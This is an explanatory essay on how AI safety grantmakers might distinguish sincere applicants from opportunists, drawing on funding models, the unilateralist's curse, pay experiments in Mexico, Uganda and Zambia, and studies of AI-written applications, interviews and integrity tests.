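The basic model treats noise as fixed. For a funder with a fixed staff, noise would probably grow with the number of applications, because reviewers would spend less time on each one. Weak applicants would then have a better chance of being funded, so more of them would apply, leaving reviewers even less time for each application.

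Making applications more laborious could interrupt this cycle. If a grant is worth $60,000 to each applicant, an opportunist with a 20 per cent chance expects to gain $12,000 by applying, while a sincere person with a 70 per cent chance expects $42,000. An application that took slightly more than $12,000 worth of time would deter only the opportunist. Some scientists already spend nearly that much. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey in which astronomers and psychologists applying to US government agencies spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, or $11,600 at $100 an hour. But an application long enough to deter the opportunist would take 120 sincere applicants over $1.4 million worth of time in total, and 36 of them would not get a grant. If hurried reviewers doubled the opportunist's chances, the application would have to take twice as long. Short applications, such as the 300-word expression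 of interest that Open Philanthropy requested in 2025, deter almost nobody.

### When applicants can try several funders

An applicant rejected by one funder can usually apply to another. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a given bad project and a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a given good one. If n funders decide independently, the chance that at least one supports the bad project is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that all reject the good one is 0.3ⁿ.

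| Independent funders | Bad project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | almost never |

The second and third funders fund most of the good projects that a single funder would miss. Adding more funders after that helps few other good projects but keeps raising the chance that a bad one is funded. Some arrangements involve many more than ten people. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), an applicant's account, reports that about 40 people can make fast grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each with an independent budget. If all 40 judged every application separately, with the same error rate, a bad project would find a backer more than 98 per cent of the time. But they may well talk to one another, and each probably sees only some of the applications.

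The funder who backs a bad project is likely to be the one who overrated it most. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem in auctions, known as the winner's curse: the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Stein-Perlman applies this to grants. If other funders could have supported a project, a grantmaker's decision makes a difference only when none of them wanted to, and they may have known something the grantmaker doesn't.

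Suppose half of all projects are good and each funder makes the errors in the table. A project that passes one funder's checks then has an 88 per cent chance of being good. That chance falls to 70 per cent if another funder has already rejected it, and to 44 per cent if two have. Some grantmakers ask other funders about an applicant and can take earlier rejections into account, but they also need to know the reasons for them. A rejection from a funder who ran out of time is hardly evidence against the project.

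*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem, which arises when several people who all want the common good can each start something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, it will happen more often than it should, because only the most optimistic of them has to favour it. At an auction the winner bears the loss, but a harmful project can hurt people who had no part in the decision, as a grantee might by publishing a method for removing the safeguards from AI models. The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone is sincere, but it also helps opportunists, who need to convince only the most credulous funder.

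Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Grantmaking could apply it by requiring approval from two out of five funders. With the same error rates, a bad project would then get money 8 per cent of the time and a good one would miss out 3 per cent of the time. Both figures are lower than with a single funder. However, each application could need up to five grantmakers to judge it, and the field is already short of them.

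*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. A rule that requires agreement can also block an unusual project that only one funder understands.

Lewars wants several funders of Coefficient Giving's size instead of one bigger one, and considers the unilateralist's curse perhaps the most worrying objection. He replies that there would probably be fewer than fifteen such funders, who could consult each other, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a firm that advises donors. He also admits that new foundations might hire people with the same views. If they did, they would make the same mistakes and together miss as many good projects as a single funder would.

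A dominant funder also makes imitation easier, because an opportunist has only one funder's tastes to learn. Lewars has been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

### Could opportunists end up with nearly all the money?

During the funding boom of 2022, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that imitators would drive out sincere researchers unless somebody stopped them. The argument drew on accounts of large companies, in which managers who care mainly about their own careers win promotion over those who care about the company. The careerists also try to get rid of principled colleagues, whose behaviour they find harder to predict. Senior managers may not notice, because they get most of their information from subordinates, who can hide bad news. In a grant-funded field, the user argued, sincere people would similarly lose the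 competition for money, find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave.

Grant programmes lack some of the features that make this plausible in a company. An ambitious manager gains power over the people below him, but most grantees have no authority outside their own projects and cannot fire a sincere rival. The comparison is closer where grantees help choose other grantees. A successful opportunist might do this if he became one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers.

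Critics replied that a first grant might be easy to get, but further money depended on results. Suppose 84 sincere people and 40 opportunists win their first grants every year. If funders renew 80 per cent of sincere grantees and 50 per cent of opportunists each year, the sincere grantees stay funded for five years on average and the opportunists for two. Once the totals stop changing, opportunists make up 16 per cent of all grantees, about half their share of new grantees.

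If opportunists impress funders so well that 90 per cent get renewals, they stay for ten years and make up 49 per cent of those funded. If sincere people also become discouraged and leave after two years, the opportunists' share rises to 70 per cent. It would approach 100 per cent only if opportunists did still more, such as putting sincere people off applying or helping their friends get past the checks. The argument that opportunists take over almost completely therefore holds only if several things go wrong at once. The reply about results works only if funders can recognise useful results, and the professor will always have good papers to show them.

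Critics also said that people who want easy money can find it elsewhere. This objection is strong for engineers whom AI companies would hire at higher pay, but weaker for people who couldn't get those jobs or who mainly want independence or status. One sceptic thought opportunists might plausibly take about 25 per cent of spending, but not nearly all of it.

Others objected to dividing people into opportunists and everyone else, because hardly anyone thinks of themselves as an opportunist and almost everyone leans a little towards whatever brings money and influence. They worried that among ten mostly sincere people, the one keenest on self-promotion would end up with the most influence.

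If plentiful money attracts opportunists, keeping it scarce might deter them, but scarcity also raises the standard for funding, which favours applicants who rehearse. When a technology company hires only the best performers in its interviews, many of them may be people who looked up the questions beforehand. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, one applicant in ten rehearses, and rehearsing adds one standard deviation to a score. If the pass mark is the average score without rehearsal, people who rehearsed make up 16 per cent of those who pass. If the pass mark is two standard deviations higher, they make up 44 per cent.

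The higher pass mark may also lead even scrupulous applicants to rehearse their answers, because rehearsing raises their chance of passing from about 2 per cent to 16 per cent. A funder could instead set a low pass mark but pay little. Applicants would then gain less by rehearsing, and people who mainly wanted the money would have less reason to apply.

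## Experiments on pay and the motives of applicants

Economists have long argued that an employer who pays little will get dedicated staff, because nobody else will take the job. Handy and Katz (1998) made this argument about nonprofit managers, and *The Economics of Vocation* (Heyes, 2005) made it about nurses. Delfgaauw and Dur (2007) reached a similar result in a mathematical model of hiring. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), the economist Frederico Finan said that anyone who takes a job for a penny must love it, while an offer of $100,000 also attracts people who want it for the wrong reasons.

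Dedication here means the yearly pay a person would give up to do this work instead of something else. She applies if the pay on offer plus her dedication is at least what she could earn elsewhere. The table shows how dedicated she must be to apply at two levels of pay.

| Best pay elsewhere | Dedication needed if the grant pays $60,000 | Dedication needed if the grant pays $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
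| $60,000 | none | none |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | none |
| $200,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
| $400,000 | $340,000 | $250,000 |

The argument for low pay is that people who could earn more elsewhere need more dedication to accept it. But at either level of pay, people with better alternatives need more dedication to apply. Someone who could earn $400,000, and would give up $300,000 of it to work on safety, applies at $150,000 but not at $60,000. The lower pay excludes her even though she is more dedicated than most of the people it attracts. Low pay therefore selects against ability, to the extent that other employers reward ability. Like the year of low-paid work discussed earlier, it also favours applicants with savings.

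Higher pay can lower or raise the average dedication of applicants, depending on how dedication relates to what they could earn elsewhere. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) show in *Strengthening State Capabilities* that higher pay lowers the average if dedication and earning power are unrelated. If dedicated people also have much better alternatives, higher pay can raise it. Suppose Ann is dedicated enough to accept $10,000 less than the $50,000 she could earn elsewhere, Beth would accept $20,000 less than her $80,000, and Carol would accept $30,000 less than her $110,000. At $45,000 only Ann applies. At $65,000 Beth applies too, but Carol, the most dedicated, applies only when the pay reaches $80,000.

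### Three field experiments

Dal Bó and colleagues tested the effect of pay in 2011, when the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. They randomly assigned 65 recruitment sites to offer a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos (about $500) and another 41 to offer 3,750 pesos. At the screening sessions, 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test and a standard questionnaire on motivation for public service. The questionnaire asked how far applicants agreed with 40 statements on subjects such as compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice.

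The higher salary attracted more able applicants. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation. This difference is small, but it is the opposite of what people who argue for low pay would expect. About 58 per cent of those selected at the higher salary took the job, compared with 43 per cent at the lower one.

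The motivation scores came from applicants' own answers, and people applying for a better-paid job have more reason to give flattering ones. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. The results were less encouraging when applicants were asked about past behaviour. At the lower salary, 60 per cent said they had done charity work in the past year, compared with about 50 per cent at the higher salary. The share who said they had volunteered hardly differed.

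The lower salary was also a good one by local standards, at about the 65th percentile of wages in the region. The experiment therefore compared decent pay with better pay, and neither would have required much sacrifice from most applicants. It also did not examine how well the new agents did their jobs, as J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* points out. (J-PAL is a research network that runs and promotes randomised trials.)

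The economist Erika Deserranno found that advertising higher pay put off the most dedicated candidates in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and oil at a small profit. Existing promoters earned very different amounts, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the same job with different figures. Some leaflets gave the highest monthly earnings (about $59), some the average ($9) and some the lowest ($2). The experiment covered 315 microfinance groups with 4,863 potential applicants, and the leaflets with the highest figure drew about three applicants per post instead of two.

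Deserranno used past volunteering in health care as a measure of motivation. In the version of the study in *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), women who had volunteered were 36 per cent less likely to apply when the leaflet listed the highest earnings than when it listed the lowest, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply. BRAC's recruiters favoured candidates who cared about the community, but this did not offset the difference. When Deserranno later invited the new promoters to donate privately to a health charity, those who had seen the highest figure gave 55 per cent less.

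Those promoters were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some may have quit because they earned less than they had expected. But when Deserranno took the promoters' motivation into account, the gap in quitting shrank by 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The published article, *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), also reports that the most socially motivated promoters did the job better.

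The women didn't know the job or BRAC, so they used the pay to guess what the work was like. In a separate test with 6,845 women, the leaflet with the highest pay figure raised the share who thought promoters did the job mainly for money from 40 to 47 per cent. Deserranno expects no such effect when people already know the job and the employer. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress volunteering and play down the earnings, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

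Some opportunists want a career step more than a salary, and an experiment in Zambia is more relevant to them. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which was run with the government in 2010 when it was hiring two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Recruitment posters promised a chance to serve the community in half of the 48 districts and a route to better jobs, such as nurse or clinical officer, in the other half. Neither poster mentioned pay. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference between the two groups' work should reflect who had applied and been hired.

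The researchers measured prosociality, the wish to help others, among the 1,585 people who came to interviews. They asked whether applicants expected to be living in the community in five to ten years. They also showed applicants pairs of circles labelled "self" and "community" and asked which overlap fitted them best. The career poster attracted people with better exam results. Their average prosociality was a little lower, at 2.34 compared with 2.51, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

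Panels of five people, including three from the local health committee, then chose whom to hire. The applicants they chose had an average prosociality of 2.55 under both posters. Random picks would typically have averaged 2.46 under the career poster and 2.54 under the community one. The panels reached their average mostly by choosing able people. Being among the top three in exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 7 for being among the top three in prosociality. Ashraf and colleagues explain the link between ability and prosociality with the same logic as the table of dedication above: an able person has good alternatives, so she applies for a modest job only if she cares about the work.

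Over the next 18 months, the health workers who had answered the career poster made 29 per cent more household visits than the others. In the areas they served, the share of underweight children was 25 per cent lower. These workers were no more likely to leave than the others, and by 2019 only 5 of the 307 health workers in the two groups had applied for the training needed for a higher post.

The traits the researchers measured explained 44 per cent of the difference in visits. The rest came from something that exams and questionnaires had missed, so the wording of an offer can sort applicants by qualities that interviewers might not see. By the end of the training, recruits from the community poster had learned that the job offered a career. In their stated motives, they then gave 27 per cent more weight to career benefits than before the training, and 15 per cent less to serving the community.

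### Why the results differ

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Salary, by a third | Advertised earnings, but not real ones | Poster about careers or community |
| Evidence of motivation | Questionnaire | Past volunteering, private donations | Plans to stay, choice of circles |
| Applicants per post | 6 | 2 to 3 | 5 interviewed |
| Motivation of applicants | Slightly higher by their own account | Lower | Perhaps slightly lower |
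| Motivation of people hired | Not reported | Lower | No difference |

Applicants in the two places knew different things about the job, which partly explains the results. In Mexico, the advertisement described a public service job, and people who registered by telephone heard the salary only after seeing it, so they learned little from the salary about what the job was for. In the Ugandan villages, the pay figure on the leaflet was one of the few facts applicants had about the job.

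The number of applicants matters too, because a selector can only choose among the people who apply. If 40 per cent of applicants are dedicated, there is a 36 per cent chance that a pool of two contains nobody dedicated, compared with 8 per cent for a pool of five. The Zambian panels had more applicants to choose from than BRAC did, and some panel members lived locally and may have known the applicants. In Mexico, the government made offers at random among applicants who had passed the intelligence test, so nobody selected for motivation.

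The measures also differ in how easily an applicant could fake them. Higher pay appeared harmless on the questionnaire in Mexico but harmful in Uganda, where the evidence included gifts of real money. In the Mexican study itself, reports of charity work pointed in the opposite direction from the questionnaire. The Mexican result is therefore much better evidence that generous pay attracts able people than that it attracts sincere ones.

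A more recent trial in Sierra Leone suggests that the effects of recruitment can also be small. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides for a talk by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, compares three ways of improving the work of agricultural advisers: changing how the government recruits them, having communities monitor them, and giving them financial incentives. Monitoring and incentives made a difference, with little damage to the advisers' other motives, while the changes to recruitment achieved little.

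### Where cheats want to work

A dishonest applicant may hope to gain more from a job than the salary. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, had students in India roll a die in private and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but very high totals showed who probably had. According to an Institute of Economic Affairs account, *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, 669 students in Bangalore rolled 42 times each, and 34 per cent reported totals that only about one honest student in a hundred would reach.

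Students who seemed to have cheated were more likely to want government jobs, though the difference was modest, at 6.3 per cent according to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*. Hanna and Wang also found that cheating on the dice task predicted corrupt behaviour among working civil servants. Questions about attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict which career a student wanted. Hiring the ablest applicants would not have changed the average tendency towards corruption.

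Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019). Students who reported their dice rolls honestly were more interested in public jobs, while dishonest students preferred private companies. The dishonest students cared more about money, and private companies paid more. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates.

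The two results are consistent if dishonest people go where they expect to gain most. Corruption is rare in Denmark, so someone who wants money has little reason to become an official there. In a country where officials take bribes, the salary may be only part of what a dishonest applicant expects to make. Cutting the salary would then do little to deter him, and might drive away honest applicants who would have no other income.

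Grantees can rarely take bribes, but a careless funder can let them keep a second income, which has a similar effect. Suppose a man with a full-time job wins $40,000 for a year of independent research, keeps the job without telling the funder, and writes a few pages at weekends. The argument for low pay assumes that he gives up other earnings to take the grant, but he gives up none, so even a small grant attracts him. A sincere researcher who leaves her job for the same $40,000 may be taking a large pay cut. Low pay can therefore separate the two only if the funder checks that grantees work on their research full-time.

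### Pay in AI safety and at AI companies

Few people in these experiments were in the position of a machine learning researcher who could join an AI company for several times the pay. In Mexico, applicants' last jobs had paid an average of 4,276 pesos a month, between the two salaries on offer, and only 14 per cent of applicants were employed when they applied. In Zambia, most applicants were farmers.

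The difference in pay is hard to estimate reliably. The size of a grant often overstates what the researcher earns, while a company salary understates what staff earn because many of them also receive shares. Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled between early 2026 and its listing, so shares an employee received early in the year could have gained nearly as much, less any dilution from new shares.

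The table at the start of this section suggests that the effect of pay depends heavily on what applicants could earn elsewhere. For someone with a $400,000 company offer, even the larger grant means a big sacrifice, so raising pay to that level would tempt few opportunists with such offers. For a recent graduate who could earn $60,000, a $150,000 grant is a large raise, and accepting it is no sign of sincerity. Low pay therefore screens out opportunists mainly among people with ordinary alternatives, while the sincere researchers it drives away are mostly those with very good offers.

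A funder could try to ask everyone for a similar sacrifice by paying each applicant the same share of her best documented job offer. At 60 per cent, someone with a $400,000 offer would receive $240,000 and someone with a $100,000 offer would receive $60,000, so both would give up 40 per cent. But two people doing the same work would then earn very different amounts, with applicants from countries with low salaries earning the least. Applicants would also have a reason to collect job offers they never meant to accept.

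A sincere researcher may prefer to work on safety inside a company rather than on a grant. Her dedication may give her equal reason to take either job, so her choice between them need not reveal how much she cares. By contrast, a Zambian farmer who wanted to improve local health could not do so equally well by staying on his farm, so his application was some evidence of his motives.

In that case, low grants would select for people who distrust the companies' safety teams, want more freedom than a company allows, or cannot get a job at one. Some of these people are sincere and able. But their acceptance of low pay would not prove dedication, because they may accept it due to a lack of alternatives or an opinion about where safety work does the most good.

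The experiments better support changing how funders advertise. A new fellowship that opens its announcement with the stipend may give strangers the same impression as the BRAC leaflet that advertised the highest pay. The effect should be weaker among people who already know the funder and the field than among the newcomers whom funders are now trying to reach. A funder can put the purpose of the work first without cutting anyone's pay. Advertising career prospects may also be safe if there are enough applicants and the selectors can recognise ability. However, the Zambian panels could consult exam results, while a grantmaker judging a new research idea has no measure of ability that is as easy to use.

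### Low pay with easy entry

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) comes close to deliberately using low pay to screen applicants. It is a former hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town, where people can live at little or no cost while they study or work on projects, many of them in AI safety. Residents ate vegan food and lived in a town that few of them would otherwise have chosen. A former resident described CEEALAR's approach as a high admission rate and low pay.

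The former resident thought this would put off ambitious opportunists and might attract lazy ones, who are less skilled at deceiving people and less likely to seek power. Suppose the room, meals and a small allowance are worth $15,000 a year. An opportunist who could earn $60,000 elsewhere would lose $45,000 by moving in. One who has no job and doesn't want one would gain the full $15,000. He would waste a room, but he would be unlikely to end up running a training programme or advising donors. Easy entry also gives applicants little reason to rehearse for an interview.

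A centre of this kind also has an advantage unrelated to pay, which is that residents can observe each other. People who share a kitchen for months see who works, who talks about the problem when no funder is present, and who spends the day in bed. A resident can deceive a funder more easily than he can deceive his housemates. But the housemates' knowledge helps the funder only if they share it, and they may be reluctant to say something that could end a friend's free accommodation. They may also believe someone is committed because they enjoy his company.

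The arrangement suits people who are young, single and healthy. Researchers with children or a mortgage are unlikely to move to Blackpool for free meals, however much they care about AI safety. Engineers with a company offer are also unlikely to move if they can get a better grant. Some members of the movement also think that frugality stopped being an informative signal once money became plentiful. Still, a few months at such a centre cost a funder much less than a $150,000 grant, so the funder can afford to admit applicants it has doubts about and see what they do. Such centres are therefore more useful for trying out newcomers than for funding experienced researchers.

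## Tests of the tools used to judge applicants

Few funders can spend months observing applicants in person. Most read an application, hold one or two interviews, call some references and occasionally pay for a trial. Researchers have tested all of these tools, mainly on people looking for ordinary jobs. Most of the studies measure how well someone did the work, and none measures whether anyone sincerely cared about the risks of AI. The studies are still useful because an opportunist has to get past the same tools.

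### Written applications

Until recently, a careful application took time to write, so employers could treat it as a signal of the kind Spence described. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined how language models affected that signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid with a price and a written proposal. The data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets between $30 and $250 and were posted from January 2021 to July 2024.

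Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal fitted its job by having a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. Four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific scores counted double, but were set to zero if the worker had copied nearly all of the text from another of their own proposals. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

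Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting his price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers responded to the job-specific part of the score, while general quality made no clear difference. Their response was reasonable, because workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing the proposal.

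A tool that saves a minute and a half could therefore ruin the signal. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that generated a proposal from the job description. Proposals later written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued a better score only as much as a $15 lower price, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer scored lower. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63.

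Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if workers could compete only on price and visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, and could no longer show they were worth it. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

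*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same button, using a simpler measure of tailoring based on the keywords that a proposal and a job description share. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting a worker for a private conversation) fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for proposals written without the button, presumably because employers could not tell which proposals had used it. A sincere researcher who spends three weeks on a grant proposal may lose credit for her effort in the same way.

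Employers turned to past work instead. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent, which favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also have been a poor substitute, since in Galdin and Silbert's estimates it and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. An AI safety funder who reacts to polished applications by relying on familiar names would make the field harder to enter, although funders say they need new people.

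### Can AI write a convincing motive?

A freelancer's proposal is mostly about the job, while a grant application also explains why the applicant wants to do the work. Two experiments from Tilburg University come closer to testing grant applications. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies then graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

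ChatGPT raised the quality of students' application letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But it did not make recruiters more likely to invite anyone to an interview. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, and neither improved. The students had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the passages on motivation, but it mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion.

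This result may not last, because the students used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2024 and current models write far better. A model also has no information about why a particular student wants to work at Philips, but an opportunist could give it a few true details from his life and get a persuasive account of how he came to worry about AI. A funder who checked those details would find them true, even though the claim that they led him to worry about AI was false.

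For the other experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues hired 401 recruiters to evaluate some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which writers had used ChatGPT. When told who had used it, the recruiters rated the best letters written without it more highly and were more willing to interview those applicants. A funder could try to make good writing informative again by asking applicants to disclose their use of AI, but dishonest applicants would be the least likely to answer truthfully.

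AI can make applicants harder or easier to judge. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to estimate each writer's expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent on average. But it made evaluators more accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, because it helped the experts among them much more than the non-experts.

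In their model, the quality of a pitch depends on effort, expertise, help from AI and chance. If expertise and chance have the same variance, the quality of a pitch written without AI explains half of the variation in expertise. If help from AI has twice that variance and is unrelated to expertise, the share drops to a quarter. It rises above a half only if the correlation between expertise and help from AI is above about 0.44, which means that experts get much more out of AI than non-experts do.

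Nobody has measured whether AI helps sincere applicants more than opportunists. A sincere researcher who has thought about the problem for years but writes poor English may gain a lot, because AI can make her argument clear to a grantmaker. An opportunist gains fluency in the field's vocabulary and a plausible account of which risks worry him. Funders can't infer an applicant's motives from whether he used AI, especially in a field where many applicants study language models for a living.

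### Research proposals and the flood of applications

Research grant proposals are longer and more technical than cover letters, and their reviewers are usually experts. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two large American universities had submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each abstract came from AI by comparing its words with those in abstracts from 2021 and in a language model's rewrites of the same abstracts.

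AI use in proposals rose sharply from 2023. At NIH, proposals with a lot of AI text were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with little, even when Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher. They found no such difference at NSF. NIH grants with more AI text also led to about 5 per cent more papers, but to no clear increase in highly cited ones. These are correlations, and AI may not have caused them. Researchers might, for example, use AI more on the proposals they work hardest on.

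Proposals with more AI text also resembled the agency's recent grants more closely. Among NSF awards, projects with high AI use were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those with low AI use. Style alone did not seem to be the cause, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts hardly changed how distinctive they were. An applicant who wants to relabel an old project can give a model the funder's published grants and ask how the project might fit among them. A grantmaker who judges applications partly by their resemblance to past successes would then reward the imitation. Sincere applicants may also follow a model's advice and drop the unusual part of their idea.

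AI also makes it easier to apply many times. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH now accepts at most six a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. If each application had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who sent 40 would have an 87 per cent chance of winning at least one grant, compared with 26 per cent for someone who sent six. The cap prevents people from applying this many times, but it has no effect on an opportunist who submits one good application.

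NIH also refuses to consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", and uses detection software to find them. If it discovers AI text after an award, it may suspend or end the grant. Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as error-prone, so the rule could hurt honest applicants whose prose resembles a machine's. The University of California, San Francisco requires its researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop their NIH applications, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. This certification is little evidence of honesty unless someone can check it, though a signed false statement may make later punishment easier.

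Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers, rose by 60 per cent in a year to 7,710, and the council has enough money to fund about one in 20. In ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, a former panel member, Mari Moora, blamed AI for much of the increase. She estimated that AI had written 60 per cent of the text she reviewed, judging by its dullness and lack of original ideas. Her estimate is doubtful, because people wrote dull proposals before ChatGPT and the Tilburg recruiters could not recognise AI text. The council had also widened the eligibility rules that year, as The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* points out, so AI can explain only part of the rise.

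No AI safety funder appears to have published figures on how many of its applicants use AI or how those applicants fare. AI probably weakens the 300-word expression of interest more than any other format, because a model can write one in seconds and it has little room for details that a funder could check. It can still show whether a project fits the programme, but a funder who uses it to reject people for sounding uncommitted is mostly testing whether they know how to sound committed.

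### Interviews

An interview can show whether an applicant understands the proposal. Someone who submitted an AI-written experimental plan may be unable to explain why it needs a particular control, or what result would make them abandon it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced that from October 2026 it would use in-person checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards, as part of a response to AI and rising demand. UKRI is also testing whether its staff can reject weak applications before expert review.

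It is hard to judge whether applicants mean what they say. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies. People whose work involves detecting lies did no better than others.

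Suppose a grantmaker with the same accuracy asks 80 sincere applicants and 20 opportunists whether they care about AI risk, and rejects everyone who seems to be lying.

| | Sincere applicants | Opportunists | Opportunists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interview | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Seem truthful | 49 | 11 | 18% |
| Seem to be lying | 31 | 9 | 23% |

He would reject 40 people, about three-quarters of them sincere, and the opportunists' share would fall by only two percentage points. Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. A researcher whose next year depends on the interview may therefore seem less sincere than someone with other options.

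Most of these experiments involved strangers who told short lies with little at stake, and the judges usually could not question them or check their stories. A grantmaker can do both, and will probably learn more from that than from watching an applicant's face. But this helps only with false claims about the past, and an opportunist can tell the truth about everything he has done and lie only about his motives.

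Interviews are better at predicting how well someone will work. Psychologists measure this with a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores on a selection test and their later job performance, where 0 means the test predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that earlier researchers had often overestimated validity by overcorrecting for the fact that employers see only the performance of people they hire.

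The table gives their estimates for four tools. In a structured interview, interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. The last column converts each coefficient into a more familiar form, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

| Tool | Validity | Share of above-average scorers who do the job better than average |
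|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so even the structured interview is often wrong. It is still clearly better than an unstructured conversation, which is what many short grant calls are. A grantmaker could easily adopt most of the method by writing the questions in advance and scoring each answer before forming an overall opinion.

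These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating in an ordinary job. A supervisor can check whether an accountant's books balance, but a new line of AI safety research may take years to judge, so the figures might be lower for research grants. The figures also don't measure motive. If able opportunists interview as well as able sincere researchers, a stricter interview will select abler people from both groups without changing the opportunists' share. Fixed questions are also easier to rehearse once former applicants have shared them.

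### Integrity and personality tests

Some employers try to measure honesty with questionnaires called integrity tests. Some of these ask directly about attitudes to theft and about past misconduct, while others ask about traits that tend to go with reliable behaviour, such as self-control. The table's estimate of 0.31 for their correlation with job performance is disputed. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) puts it at only 0.15. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct at work, but it was much stronger when workers reported their own misconduct than when the evidence came from records or other people. This may be because someone who admits to bad behaviour on a test will probably also admit to it in a survey.

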